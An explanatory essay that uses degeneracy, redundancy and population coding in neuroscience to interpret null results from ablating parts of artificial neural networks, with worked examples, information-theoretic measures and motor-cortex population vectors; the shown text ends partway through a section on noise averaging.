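# Degeneracy and population coding in the brain as precedents for explaining diffuse causation in artificial neural networks

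## Why can removing one part change nothing when the parts together cause the outcome?

Neuroscientists use degeneracy and population coding to explain why many brain functions survive the loss of neurons. Degeneracy means that structurally different elements can produce the same function in some conditions and different functions in others. In a population code, many neurons together represent a quantity, such as the direction of an arm movement, although each carries only imprecise information about it. The oldest way to find out what a part of the brain does is to remove it and see what goes wrong. Both ideas complicate this method, because removing a part that was contributing often causes no problem.

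Researchers who study artificial neural networks now run the same kind of experiment on language models, and they often see no change either. One possible reason is diffuse causation, in which many components jointly produce an outcome, each has a small effect, and most are individually dispensable.

### Neurons, layers and attention heads

A biological neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, combines them in its cell body and sends spikes, electrical pulses of about two milliseconds, down a longer fibre called the axon. A neuron's spikes look much alike, but their timing and frequency vary. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate, the most common measure of how strongly it responds to something. *A memristive spiking neuron with firing rate coding* traces the idea to E.D. Adrian's 1926 work on sensory neurons. Firing rates vary widely between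 cells. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about one spike every two seconds for the granule cells of the cerebellum, which make up half the neurons in the brain, and 500 or more a second for some other neurons.

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Training sets the weights. A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the previous layer's output. Most language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and add another component, the attention head. For each token, a head calculates how much information to draw from other tokens and brings it across. Several heads run in parallel in every layer, so a researcher can switch off one while the others keep running, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting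 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Neurons, heads and layers are what researchers usually study in mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

### Taking parts away

A lesion permanently damages or removes brain tissue. Inactivation temporarily silences neurons with a drug, cooling or light. *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* distinguishes the two by cell death, which permanently removes neurons from the circuit.

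The counterpart in an artificial network is ablation, which replaces a component's activity with zero, with its average or with the value it took on another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats lesions and ablations as the same kind of test. Zero is the simplest replacement, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that it typically puts the network in a state unlike those that occurred in training, whereas a value from another input does occur naturally.

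All these experiments rely on what philosophers call interventionism, the idea that X causes Y if some change to X would change Y. The change has to be surgical, meaning that it may affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Its reading correlates with storms because air pressure causes both, but setting the dial by hand does not cause a storm. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to brains and language models.

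X can be a cause of Y even if removing X leaves Y unchanged. The definition requires only that some change to X would alter Y in some circumstances, and a removal experiment tests one change in one set of circumstances.

### A hundred votes

Suppose a hundred units feed into one output, which fires if at least 51 of them are active. On a certain input, 80 are active.

Removing one of the 80 active units leaves 79 votes, so the output still fires. It also fires after 29 removals, which leave 51 votes, the minimum it needs. Removing any 30 leaves 50, and the output turns off.

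If an experimenter removes one unit at a time, putting each back before removing the next, the count falls to 79 in 80 of the hundred trials. It stays at 80 in the other 20, because the removed unit was already silent. The output still fires in every trial, so the experimenter records zero effect for all hundred units, whether or not they helped produce the outcome. These individual effects add up to zero, although removing all 80 active units together would stop the output. Testing pairs would not help, because removing any of the 3,160 pairs of active units also has no effect. The smallest sets whose removal stops the output contain thirty active units, and there are about nine billion trillion such sets.

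All hundred measurements are correct. With the other 79 votes in place, the output does not need any particular unit. Testing whether an active unit contributed takes a different experiment. If we hold 50 of the other active units on and switch the rest off, the output depends entirely on that unit. Interventionists count X as a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while everything else stays fixed at some value, so all 80 active units are direct causes of the output.

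Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same puzzle with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Changing any single vote would not change the result, and they remark that people call such a cause somewhat "diffuse". Their solution is to give each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the hundred-vote example, 29 other units would have to be removed first, so each active unit's responsibility is 1/30 and each silent unit's is 0.

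Another way to measure a part's contribution is the Shapley value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) use in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. This measure from game theory averages the difference a part makes over all the groups it could join. If the units join one by one in random order, the output comes on when the fifty-first active unit joins. Each of the 80 active units is equally likely to be that one, so each gets 1/80. These shares add up to the whole outcome, which the degrees of responsibility do not. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra as an example. The other string players usually cover for a missing one, so each has a small value, but the sum for the section can be large.

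The result of the one-at-a-time test also depends on the input. If another input activates only 51 units, just enough to reach the threshold, removing any one of them switches the output off. All 51 then look indispensable, even though the wiring and the threshold haven't changed.

Removing one part can seem to change nothing partly because the output is either on or off. An experimenter who could read the vote count would see it fall from 80 to 79. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes a similar problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model got 99.5% of items right on a simple copying task. With a score so close to perfect, an ablation can substantially lower the probability the model assigns to the right answer without changing any of its answers. Huang concludes that the result of ablating a single head,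 whether positive or null, is "not self-certifying". A finer measure has limits too, particularly in brains, where a neuron's response can vary considerably from one trial to the next even when the conditions barely change, as *Estimation of neuronal firing rate using Bayesian Adaptive Kernel Smoother (BAKS)* notes. That variation could easily hide a loss of one part in eighty.

Unlike most real networks, the example works perfectly until it fails completely. When early researchers disabled units at random, performance tended to decline gradually, as it does in brains. This is usually called graceful degradation (Millière and Buckner). Voting is compatible with it, because a network with many outputs, each with its own margin, would lose those outputs a few at a time.

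Removing a single part can give a misleading picture of its influence, as Fakhar and Hilgetag showed with a very small network they evolved to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. They damaged its nodes and connections, first singly and then in many combinations. Removing node 0 alone had little effect on the score. Yet when they used the combined removals to rank the nodes, node 0 was the most influential, and cutting its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. The weights stayed fixed, so the network could not have relearned the task after the damage.

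### Copies, backups and votes

Removing one part can have no detectable effect when many parts each contribute weakly to the outcome or, more simply, when two parts are identical copies. Kadem and Zheng observe that if A and B carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one does little and removing both does a lot. This is redundancy in the strict sense, in which identical or fully interchangeable elements perform the same function.

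A backup works differently, because it changes its activity when the first part fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from genetics in which one group of genes produces a trait while a second group lies inactive. If the first group stops working, the second becomes active and produces the trait instead, so a geneticist who knocks out only the first group sees no difference. If the geneticist holds the second group inactive and then varies the first, the trait varies with it. When the remaining parts change in a way that restores the function, the change is called compensation. Language models appear to have something similar. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites earlier work that found "backup heads", which take over when researchers ablate the primary ones.

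With votes, the remaining 79 units work exactly as before, and none of them could produce the outcome alone.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more causes are present than it needs, so that it would still occur if any one of them were removed. Copies and surplus votes both fit that description. A backup does not quite fit, because it was doing nothing at the time. This case is known as pre-emption. In a standard example used by Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise.

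In principle, an experimenter can tell the three apart. Recording from the remaining parts during the removal would reveal a backup, because their activity changes to make up for the loss only in that case. Removing more parts would separate copies from votes, since two copies fail at the second removal and the votes fail only at the thirtieth. In practice, the evidence is often insufficient to distinguish them. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* describes experiments that used light to silence two areas of the motor cortex in mice. Silencing one area generally had less effect than silencing both, and during the delay before the mice answered, their ability to discriminate withstood the loss of either area alone. Other parts of the brain may have compensated, or the two areas may be redundant, and the study does not establish which. Recovery after a stroke does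 not settle the question, because that kind of compensation takes much longer to develop.

The word "redundancy" adds to the confusion. When ablating single units barely changed a model's predictions, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) attributed this to "redundancy, not irrelevance". It explains that training spreads each feature over many carriers, but that could describe units that each contribute a small vote as well as units that hold copies of the same feature.

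### Why neuroscience is the natural precedent

Neuroscientists have had to make sense of such null results since Karl Lashley's lesion experiments of the 1920s. *Neurobiological reduction* lists degeneracy and compensation among the features of nervous systems that can lead researchers to leave a real component out of an explanation. Suppressing a part may have no visible effect even when other methods give good evidence that it matters. In macaques, researchers used light to suppress part of MT, an area with a key role in the perception of motion, and the effect on the animals' judgements faded. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* therefore advises caution about inactivations that fail to affect behaviour.

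Researchers can study both brains and artificial networks by removing parts, and they face the same problem in interpreting the results. This parallel doesn't require the two kinds of system to be alike in detail, and Millière and Buckner acknowledge major differences between nervous systems that evolved over millions of years and networks that engineers designed. Some of these differences make ablation experiments easier in artificial networks, where engineers can undo a removal perfectly, run the identical input again and try combinations of removals that no animal experiment could attempt.

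Removing one part can change nothing in artificial networks, as in brains. It is not yet settled whether the causal arrangements that neuroscientists found behind this result also exist in artificial networks and, if so, which of the explanations developed for brains would apply.

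## What is degeneracy, and how does it differ from redundancy?

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job, and argued that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. Because degenerate elements differ in structure, they may do different jobs in other circumstances, whereas redundant elements cannot because they are identical.

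Edelman and Gally associated redundancy with engineering. Engineers often install a second copy of a vulnerable part, such as a spare pump, so that a machine can survive a fault. The copy protects against random breakdowns, but it adds no new ability and has the same weaknesses as the original, so dirt that clogs one pump will probably clog the other. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, apply the distinction to the control of movement and describe redundant elements as robust to loss but rigid. A disturbance that affects one redundant solution affects them all, whereas a set of different solutions may lose only some.

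### Codons, antibodies and missing genes

The genetic code is the standard example of degeneracy. Genes specify proteins in three-letter units called codons, most of which stand for an amino acid. There are 64 codons and only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* gives the example of serine. The codons UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all specify it, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them doesn't change the protein.

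The immune system is another of the paper's examples. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies before it encounters any particular infection. When a foreign substance arrives, many antibodies with different structures can bind to it, some tightly and some weakly. One of them may also bind to a second substance that the others can't, so antibodies that are interchangeable against one infection may not be interchangeable against another.

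Edelman and Gally also pointed to gene knockouts, in which geneticists disable a gene and often see no visible effect. In 1998, researchers reported that mice without myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, were fertile and could exercise normally. Researchers later found that such mice had denser capillaries in the heart, greater blood flow there and more red blood cells. The mice were getting oxygen to their muscles by means very different from a spare copy of myoglobin.

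Without those later measurements, the knockout would have been weak evidence of degeneracy. An animal can also survive losing a gene because it has a duplicate of that gene, or because it never needs the gene's function in a laboratory cage. Geneticists can sometimes narrow down the cause by deleting two genes together, as they have in fruit flies.

The myoglobin case is a backup because other parts of the body changed to make up for the loss. But degeneracy doesn't require a backup. Copies, backups and votes differ in how parts combine to produce an outcome, whereas degeneracy and redundancy differ in whether the parts are alike. The parts involved in a backup or a vote can be duplicates or quite different. In the example of the hundred units, any active unit could replace any other, so they are redundant even though none could switch on the output alone.

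### A condition and a product of natural selection

Edelman and Gally made a stronger claim than that degeneracy is common. They held that natural selection requires it and inevitably produces it.

Selection requires differences between individuals. If every function depended on exactly one structure, almost any change to a structure would damage a function, and the altered individuals would tend to die out. Degeneracy lets a population accumulate differences that do no immediate harm. When the environment changes, some of those differences may begin to matter, and selection can then act on them. *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) also links degeneracy to the variability between individuals that gives a population the potential to evolve.

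The second half of the claim depends on selection acting on results. An animal survives if its muscles get enough oxygen, whichever combination of proteins and blood vessels delivers it. Evolution has no designer to give each part one job and remove any overlap, so different structures that work well enough can persist side by side.

Degeneracy that exists now can support selection later, which can then preserve new degeneracy, so the claim isn't circular. But "inevitable" is harder to defend than "necessary". Alternatives can survive because selection acts on results, but they have to arise first, and selection might eliminate them because maintaining them takes resources. Gene duplication is one way they arise, and it can make redundancy an early stage of degeneracy. The two copies of the gene start out redundant, and they become degenerate if mutations make them different while both can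 still do the original job.

### Putting numbers on the two ideas

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already proposed a way to measure both properties in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). They thought the lack of a formal theory was largely why biologists had not fully adopted the idea of degeneracy.

Their measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If X is a system and O is its output, then

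MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

where H(X) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the system's state, H(O) is that of the output, and H(X, O) is that of the two taken together. If the output is an exact copy of one coin toss, all three entropies are 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the output is unrelated to the toss, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is 0.

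Suppose that the system has n elements and that Xᵢ is one of them. Redundancy is

R(X; O) = Σᵢ MI(Xᵢ; O) − MI(X; O)

The first term is the sum of the information each element carries about the output on its own. The second is the information the whole system carries about the output. The two are equal and R is 0 if the elements carry separate information, but if they carry the same information, the sum counts it several times and R is positive.

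Degeneracy is

D(X; O) = Σₖ [ ⟨MI(Xᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MI(X; O) ]

k is the size of a subset of elements and runs from 1 to n. Xᵏ is any subset of that size, and the angle brackets mean the average over all such subsets. The second term is the information a subset would carry if information grew in proportion to subset size. D sums the differences between the actual averages and these proportional values. It is large when small subsets already carry much of the information that the whole system carries.

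### Why they injected noise

Mutual information does not show the direction of causation. A group of neurons can share information with an output because the neurons drive it, because the output feeds back to them, or because something else drives both. Paclet and Duprat note that all three happen at once in the spinal circuits that control movement. Neurons drive the muscles, sensors in the muscles send signals back, and commands from the brain both influence the circuit and start the movement that activates the sensors.

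Tononi, Sporns and Edelman dealt with this by intervening on the system. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) describes the procedure. It starts from a system whose activity does not vary, so its mutual information with the output is 0. The experimenter then injects independent random noise into each element of one subset and measures the mutual information between that subset and the output. Because nothing else is varying, the shared information must come from the subset's effect on the output. The experimenter repeats this for every subset. The resulting quantities, marked with a superscript P for perturbation, replace the ordinary mutual information in both formulas.

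Suppose a four-element system gains a fifth element that receives a copy of the signal but has no connection to the output. The fifth element would share information with the output, but injecting noise into it would not change the output, so its score would correctly fall to 0.

### Three systems of four elements

Ordinary mutual information is enough for small examples where we already know that the elements drive the output. Let a, b, c and d be four independent coin tosses.

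In one four-element system, each element carries a different coin toss, and the output consists of all four tosses. Each element gives 1 bit of information about the output, for a sum of 4, and the whole system also gives 4, so redundancy is 4 − 4 = 0. Any two elements give 2 bits and any three give 3. Because the information grows in proportion to the number of elements, degeneracy is also 0.

If all four elements carry the same toss, a, which is also the output, each element gives 1 bit, and so does the whole system. Redundancy is therefore 4 − 1 = 3. Subsets of every size give 1 bit, whereas the proportional line gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for subsets of one to four elements. Degeneracy is the sum of the gaps, 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5.

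In a third system, the output again consists of all four tosses, but the elements carry the overlapping pairs ab, bc, cd and da. Each element gives 2 bits, so redundancy is 8 − 4 = 4. Of the six ways to choose two elements, four give 3 bits, such as ab with bc, and two give all 4 bits, ab with cd and bc with da. The average is 3.33 bits. Any three elements give all 4 bits. The values on the proportional line are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, so degeneracy is 1 + 1.33 + 1 + 0 = 3.33.

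| | Independent tosses | Copies of one toss | Overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average information in one element | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average information in two elements | 2 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Average information in three elements | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Information in all four | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 1.5 | 3.33 |
| Degeneracy divided by total information | 0 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

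Removing any one element from the copies or from the overlapping pairs loses no information about the output, so testing the elements one at a time would give the same null result for both systems. Removing two elements loses information only from the pairs, and only for some choices. For example, removing ab and bc loses b, but if ab and cd are removed, the other two elements still carry everything.

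As hoped, the measure gives the higher degeneracy score to the overlapping pairs. But it doesn't give the copies a score of 0, even though they are fully redundant. Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system is not degenerate, because the overlap within its small groups cancels out the overlap in the whole. In this example the cancellation is incomplete, because the overlap among k copies is k − 1 bits and the proportional share is 3k/4 bits, and these are equal only when k is 4.

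Dividing by total information reverses the order. The copies score 1.5 per bit and the pairs 0.83. No subset can carry more information than the whole system, so the highest possible score for four elements is 1.5 per bit, and exact copies reach it. The pairs score higher on the undivided measure partly because their output contains four times as much information. When the measure is used to compare systems with different outputs, the choice of whether to divide can therefore determine which system looks more degenerate.

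Injecting noise doesn't remove the problem. Independent noise would make the four copies differ, so their score would depend on how the output combines them. If the output counts how many of the four are on, as in a vote, redundancy is about 1.97 and degeneracy is about 1.27, which is still above 0 even though the four are copies.

The formula can't exclude copies because it has no term for structural difference. *Entropy, mutual information, and systematic measures of structured spiking neural networks* (2019) describes degeneracy as high when many structurally different components can perform similar functions. The calculation measures only the functional similarity, so users have to establish separately that the components differ.

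### Where the measures break down

Redundancy, as Tononi and his co-authors defined it, is a net figure. Synergy is the information that two elements provide together but neither provides alone, and Paclet and Duprat point out that the formula subtracts it from overlap. A score of 0 may therefore mean that overlap and synergy have cancelled out.

Suppose two elements carry the same coin toss, p, and two others carry separate tosses, q and r. The output consists of p and whether q and r match. The first two elements each give 1 bit about the output, the other two give nothing on their own, and all four together give 2 bits, so redundancy is 0. Degeneracy is also 0, since pairs of elements give 1 bit on average and triples give 1.5. Four independent tosses would have the same scores. Yet removing either copy of p would lose no information about the output, whereas removing q or r would lose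 half of it.

Kocaoglu and Alexander found other difficulties when they applied the degeneracy measure to simulated networks of ten binary nodes. They expected degeneracy to fall as they cut connections in stages, but in fully deterministic networks it rose. They suggested that the measure could not distinguish a node whose output was steady because it was robust from one whose output was steady because it had been cut off. When they gave every node a small probability of flipping at random, degeneracy fell as expected. Some individual networks also had negative scores, whose biological meaning is unclear.

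Size is the most serious obstacle. A network of 100 such nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and a simulation would need at least that many steps to visit each one once. Kocaoglu and Alexander conclude that the calculation is unfeasible even for moderately sized networks. The number of subsets grows just as fast. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form more than 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers could sample some of these subsets, but their estimate would depend on which ones they sampled.

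Even so, the measures capture partial overlap precisely, whereas the verbal definition leaves it vague. *Degeneracy*, a review of the concept's role in evolution, describes degenerate components as both functionally redundant and functionally independent. In the models of Tononi and his co-authors, more degenerate networks were also more complex, and complexity was low both when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together.

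### How different is "structurally different"?

No two neurons are physically identical. If any structural difference were enough, almost every case of functional overlap in biology would count as degeneracy and almost none as redundancy. A useful definition has to specify which structural differences matter.

Paclet and Duprat illustrate this point with an example from Albantakis and colleagues, in which four neurons send signals to a fifth. In one version, each of the four can make the fifth fire on its own, and the review calls them redundant causes. In the other, each is too weak to do so alone and their strengths differ, so only some combinations make the fifth fire. The review calls those combinations degenerate.

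Suppose the fifth neuron fires when its total input reaches 10. If each input has a strength of 12, any one of them is enough, and the inputs are redundant. If the strengths are 7, 5, 4 and 2, the smallest combinations that work are 7 with 5, 7 with 4, and 5 with 4 and 2. This is degeneracy, because the combinations differ in size and membership but produce the same result.

The four input neurons are the same in both versions, and only the strengths of their connections differ. Calling the second version degenerate therefore depends on treating connection strength as part of a neuron's structure. Paclet and Duprat observe that if structure meant only the cell body, the second version would be redundant too. The threshold also matters, because lowering it from 10 to 2 would let each of the unequal inputs fire the neuron alone, without any change to the inputs.

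No neutral level of description would settle the matter. Paclet and Duprat respond by ignoring the physical make-up of elements and comparing only their effects on the output. This makes the idea measurable, but the distinction between degeneracy and redundancy then depends entirely on the output.

### The same function, under which conditions?

Whether two elements have the same function depends on what we count as the output. Paclet and Duprat give the example of two settings of a spinal circuit, one that bends the elbow by 43 degrees and another that bends it by 47. The settings might count as equivalent if the output is the size of the movement, but not if it is the exact timing of the neurons' activity.

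A simulated circuit of 12 neurons that controls an elbow joint shows how much this choice can matter. The simulation includes muscle spindles, which respond to a muscle's length and the speed at which it stretches, and tendon organs, which respond to tension. When researchers removed the signals from the tendon organs, the arm could still move smoothly, but the circuit could no longer produce the three-part pattern of muscle activity that normally accompanies large, fast movements. The tendon organs were therefore dispensable for smooth movement but necessary for the three-part pattern.

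Even with the output fixed, elements that look interchangeable may differ when conditions change. Paclet and Duprat explain that tension and the speed of stretching change together while a limb accelerates, so the two kinds of sensor carry nearly the same information. When the limb holds still, tension can change without any change in length, and the signals separate. Someone who observed the limb only during acceleration could not tell whether the second sensor duplicated the first.

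Paclet and Duprat conclude that observations under a single set of conditions can never distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. Redundant elements succeed and fail together, whereas degenerate ones can respond differently to new conditions. To demonstrate degeneracy, researchers therefore have to find several solutions that produce the same behaviour, work out how each is organised, and test them under new conditions. Researchers have run such a test on two circuits in the crab's stomach, which produce the same rhythm but respond differently to a hormone.

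The genetic code also meets this criterion. Under ordinary conditions, codons for the same amino acid produce the same protein. But when Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel (2013) starved bacteria of an amino acid, the cells made protein up to a hundred times faster with some of its codons than with others. Kocaoglu and Alexander mention this effect, which is known as "degeneracy lifting".

However, a single difference can show that two elements are not interchangeable, but matching results cannot prove that they are, because an untested condition might still reveal a difference. The crab circuits responded similarly to a sensory signal, so an experimenter who tested only that signal would have missed the difference between them. Claims of redundancy are therefore always provisional, at least for elements not known to be exact copies.

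Paclet and Duprat argue that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation, rather than a property of the system alone, just as a substance is soluble only in relation to a solvent. By the same argument, degeneracy also depends on the timescale. Two motor units, each a neuron with the muscle fibres it controls, may be interchangeable during a movement that lasts a fraction of a second. After weeks of training or immobilisation, their fibres may have changed in different ways, so that one can no longer replace the other.

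This relational view is persuasive, but it sets a considerably higher standard of evidence. A claim that part of a brain or network is degenerate is incomplete unless it specifies what the part does, what else can do the same thing, and under what conditions the two function differently.

### Degeneracy as uncertainty about causes

*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms differently. It uses a theory that treats perception and action as the updating of beliefs about what causes sensations, where a "belief" is a set of probabilities and need not be conscious. Degeneracy is the entropy of those beliefs after an observation, so it is high when many causes could explain the observation. Redundancy is how far the beliefs moved from what they were before the observation.

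One of their simple examples is lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. Suppose an observer initially gives each hand a probability of one half and learns only that the cup went up. The probabilities stay at one half, so degeneracy is 1 bit and redundancy is 0. If the observer then sees that the right hand did it, degeneracy falls to 0 and redundancy rises to 1 bit. An observer who had expected the right hand with a probability of 90% would revise their beliefs less, and redundancy would be only about 0.15 bits.

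In this formulation, redundancy equals a term that depends on how improbable the inferred causes seemed beforehand, minus degeneracy. When that term is fixed, more degeneracy means less redundancy. For Tononi and his co-authors, by contrast, degenerate systems must have overlapping contributions, so they tend to score highly on both measures.

Sajid and colleagues' belief-based definition has the advantage of measuring degeneracy and redundancy in the same units, and like Paclet and Duprat's account, it makes them depend on context. It is less suited to explaining why damage does no harm, because the entropy measures uncertainty about which cause was at work, and a system can have a spare route without any such uncertainty. Once the person has seen the right hand lift the cup, for example, degeneracy is 0, although the left hand could still lift it if the right were injured. The definition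 also requires a full model of the system's beliefs, which neuroscientists can write down for a simulation but would have to infer for a real brain.

### Other uses of the word

Terminology is inconsistent even within biology. *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders* (2021) uses "redundancy" to describe how vastly different configurations of cells and synapses can enable the same circuit function. Edelman and Gally would call this degeneracy. Kocaoglu and Alexander list "distributed robustness" and "functional redundancy" among the other names for degeneracy. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, degeneracy is a coefficient that equals 0 when every cause has its own unique effect and rises as more causes share the same effects. The coefficient does not distinguish between similar and different causes.

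*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses "solution degeneracy" for the finding that networks trained on the same task can perform similarly while working very differently inside. This is close to the biological sense, but the alternatives belong to separate networks, so any one network may not contain a second way to do the task.

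Degeneracy has a more distant meaning in the study of loss landscapes. A network's loss measures its errors, and the landscape is how the loss varies with the weights. Mathematicians call a minimum degenerate if the landscape has no curvature there in at least one direction (formally, if the matrix of second derivatives has an eigenvalue of 0). Often this means that the weights can change together without affecting performance. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with the task of returning the input unchanged. Weights of 1 and 1 work perfectly, as do 2 and ½ or any other pair whose product is 1, so the best solutions form a curve and every point on it is degenerate. But neither weight is dispensable, because setting either one to 0 makes the output 0 for every input.

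## How can many imprecise neurons carry a precise signal?

In the hundred-vote example, each unit could only vote for or against a single outcome. The motor cortex, which helps control voluntary movement, seems to combine votes for many different directions. Each neuron there fires during reaches in a wide range of directions, so no single neuron specifies where the arm will go, yet monkeys reach accurately. One explanation is a population code, in which each neuron votes for the direction it fires most for and the combined votes indicate where the arm is about to move.

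### A cell's preferred direction

A tuning curve describes how a neuron's firing rate varies with some quantity, such as the direction of a movement. For many cells in the motor cortex, a cosine fits the curve well:

firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, the one in which it fires most. The constant b is the cell's baseline rate, and k is the most that the rate rises above or falls below that baseline. In one cell recorded in the 1980s, b and k were both about 17 spikes a second, so the cell fired at about 35 spikes a second during movements in its preferred direction, at 17 during movements at right angles to it, and hardly at all during movements the opposite way.

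Such a cell is a poor guide to direction. A cosine is nearly flat at its peak, so a movement 20 degrees away from the preferred direction lowers the cell's rate by only about one spike a second, which trial-to-trial variation can easily hide. Different movements can also produce the same rate, such as movements on a flat surface 60 degrees to the left and 60 degrees to the right of the preferred direction.

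### The population vector

In *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (1988), Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz tested a way of combining many such cells, which Georgopoulos and other co-authors had proposed in 1983 for two-dimensional movements. Two rhesus monkeys reached from a central point towards targets in eight directions in three-dimensional space, and the researchers analysed 475 directionally tuned cells. For each movement, they gave every cell an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the change in the cell's firing from baseline, and the arrow was reversed if firing fell below baseline. They called these arrows "votes" and their sum the population vector.

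Across the eight directions, the population vector was 14.6 degrees away from the actual direction of movement on average. When recalculated every 20 milliseconds, it pointed in the right direction before the arm moved, 160 milliseconds earlier in one example.

This accuracy depends on how the cells are tuned as well as how many there are. Georgopoulos and colleagues proved that the vector points exactly the right way if each tuning curve is symmetrical around its peak, the preferred directions are evenly spread, and the strength of a cell's tuning is unrelated to its preferred direction. If too many cells prefer the same direction, they pull the vector towards it, and recording more cells with the same bias does not correct this.

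To see how much the result depended on the number of cells, they recalculated the vector from random samples of between 10 and 475 cells. Its direction varied only slightly more as the samples shrank to about 150 cells, but below that the variation rose quickly. They concluded that the code was "relatively immune to cell loss", though they tested this only by calculation, not by removing cells from a monkey. Random sampling also removes cells of all preferred directions roughly equally, whereas real damage might destroy a group of cells with similar preferences. And because the researchers had not recorded the cells simultaneously, they simulated each cell's trial-to-trial variation separately, which left out any variation that the cells share.

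### Losing one vote in eight, or one in eighty

A small example shows why one neuron matters little. Suppose eight neurons have preferred directions 45 degrees apart on a flat surface, all with cosine tuning and k = 1, and the arm moves at 20 degrees. Each neuron's change in firing is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the movement. Multiplying that change by the cosine and sine of the preferred direction gives the horizontal and vertical parts of the neuron's arrow.

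| Preferred direction | Change in firing | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90° | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 135° | −0.42 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 180° | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 225° | −0.91 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 270° | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 315° | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 3.76 | 1.37 |

An arrow with these totals points at exactly 20 degrees. If we remove the neuron that prefers 45 degrees, the totals fall to 3.12 and 0.73, and the arrow points at about 13 degrees, an error of 7 degrees. With eighty neurons, ten for each direction, the totals are ten times as large. Removing one of the neurons that prefer 45 degrees subtracts the same 0.64 from each total, so the arrow turns by only 0.6 degrees.

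Removing all ten of those neurons would bring back the 7-degree error. But removing the forty neurons that prefer 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees would cause no error, because the remaining preferred directions would still be evenly spaced. The arrow would be half as long but point the same way. The error therefore depends on which neurons are missing as well as how many.

The neuron that prefers 225 degrees contributes as much as the one that prefers 45, although its firing has dropped. An experimenter who looked only for neurons that became more active would miss half the contributors.

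How far the estimate shifts also depends on how a neuron is removed. Taking its arrow out of the sum is like holding the neuron at its baseline. If we silence it instead, its rate falls to zero, and a reader that still subtracts the baseline will add an arrow pointing away from the neuron's preferred direction. With b = 1, silencing the neuron that prefers 45 degrees shifts the eight-neuron estimate by 19.5 degrees rather than 7, and the eighty-neuron estimate by 1.2 degrees rather than 0.6. Ablating part of an artificial network involves the same choice between setting its activation to zero and setting it to an average.

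### Averaging out noise

The neurons in the example were perfectly reliable, but real neurons' responses vary from trial to trial. Neuroscientists call this variation noise. Pooling many neurons can reduce it, because one neuron's chance increase tends to cancel another's chance decrease.

Suppose N neurons carry the same signal, each has noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is Nσ² from the individual neurons plus N(N − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

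σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second does not, since averaging cannot remove noise that all the neurons share.

| Number of neurons | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.28σ² |
| 50 | 0.02σ² | 0.216σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.208σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.2008σ² |

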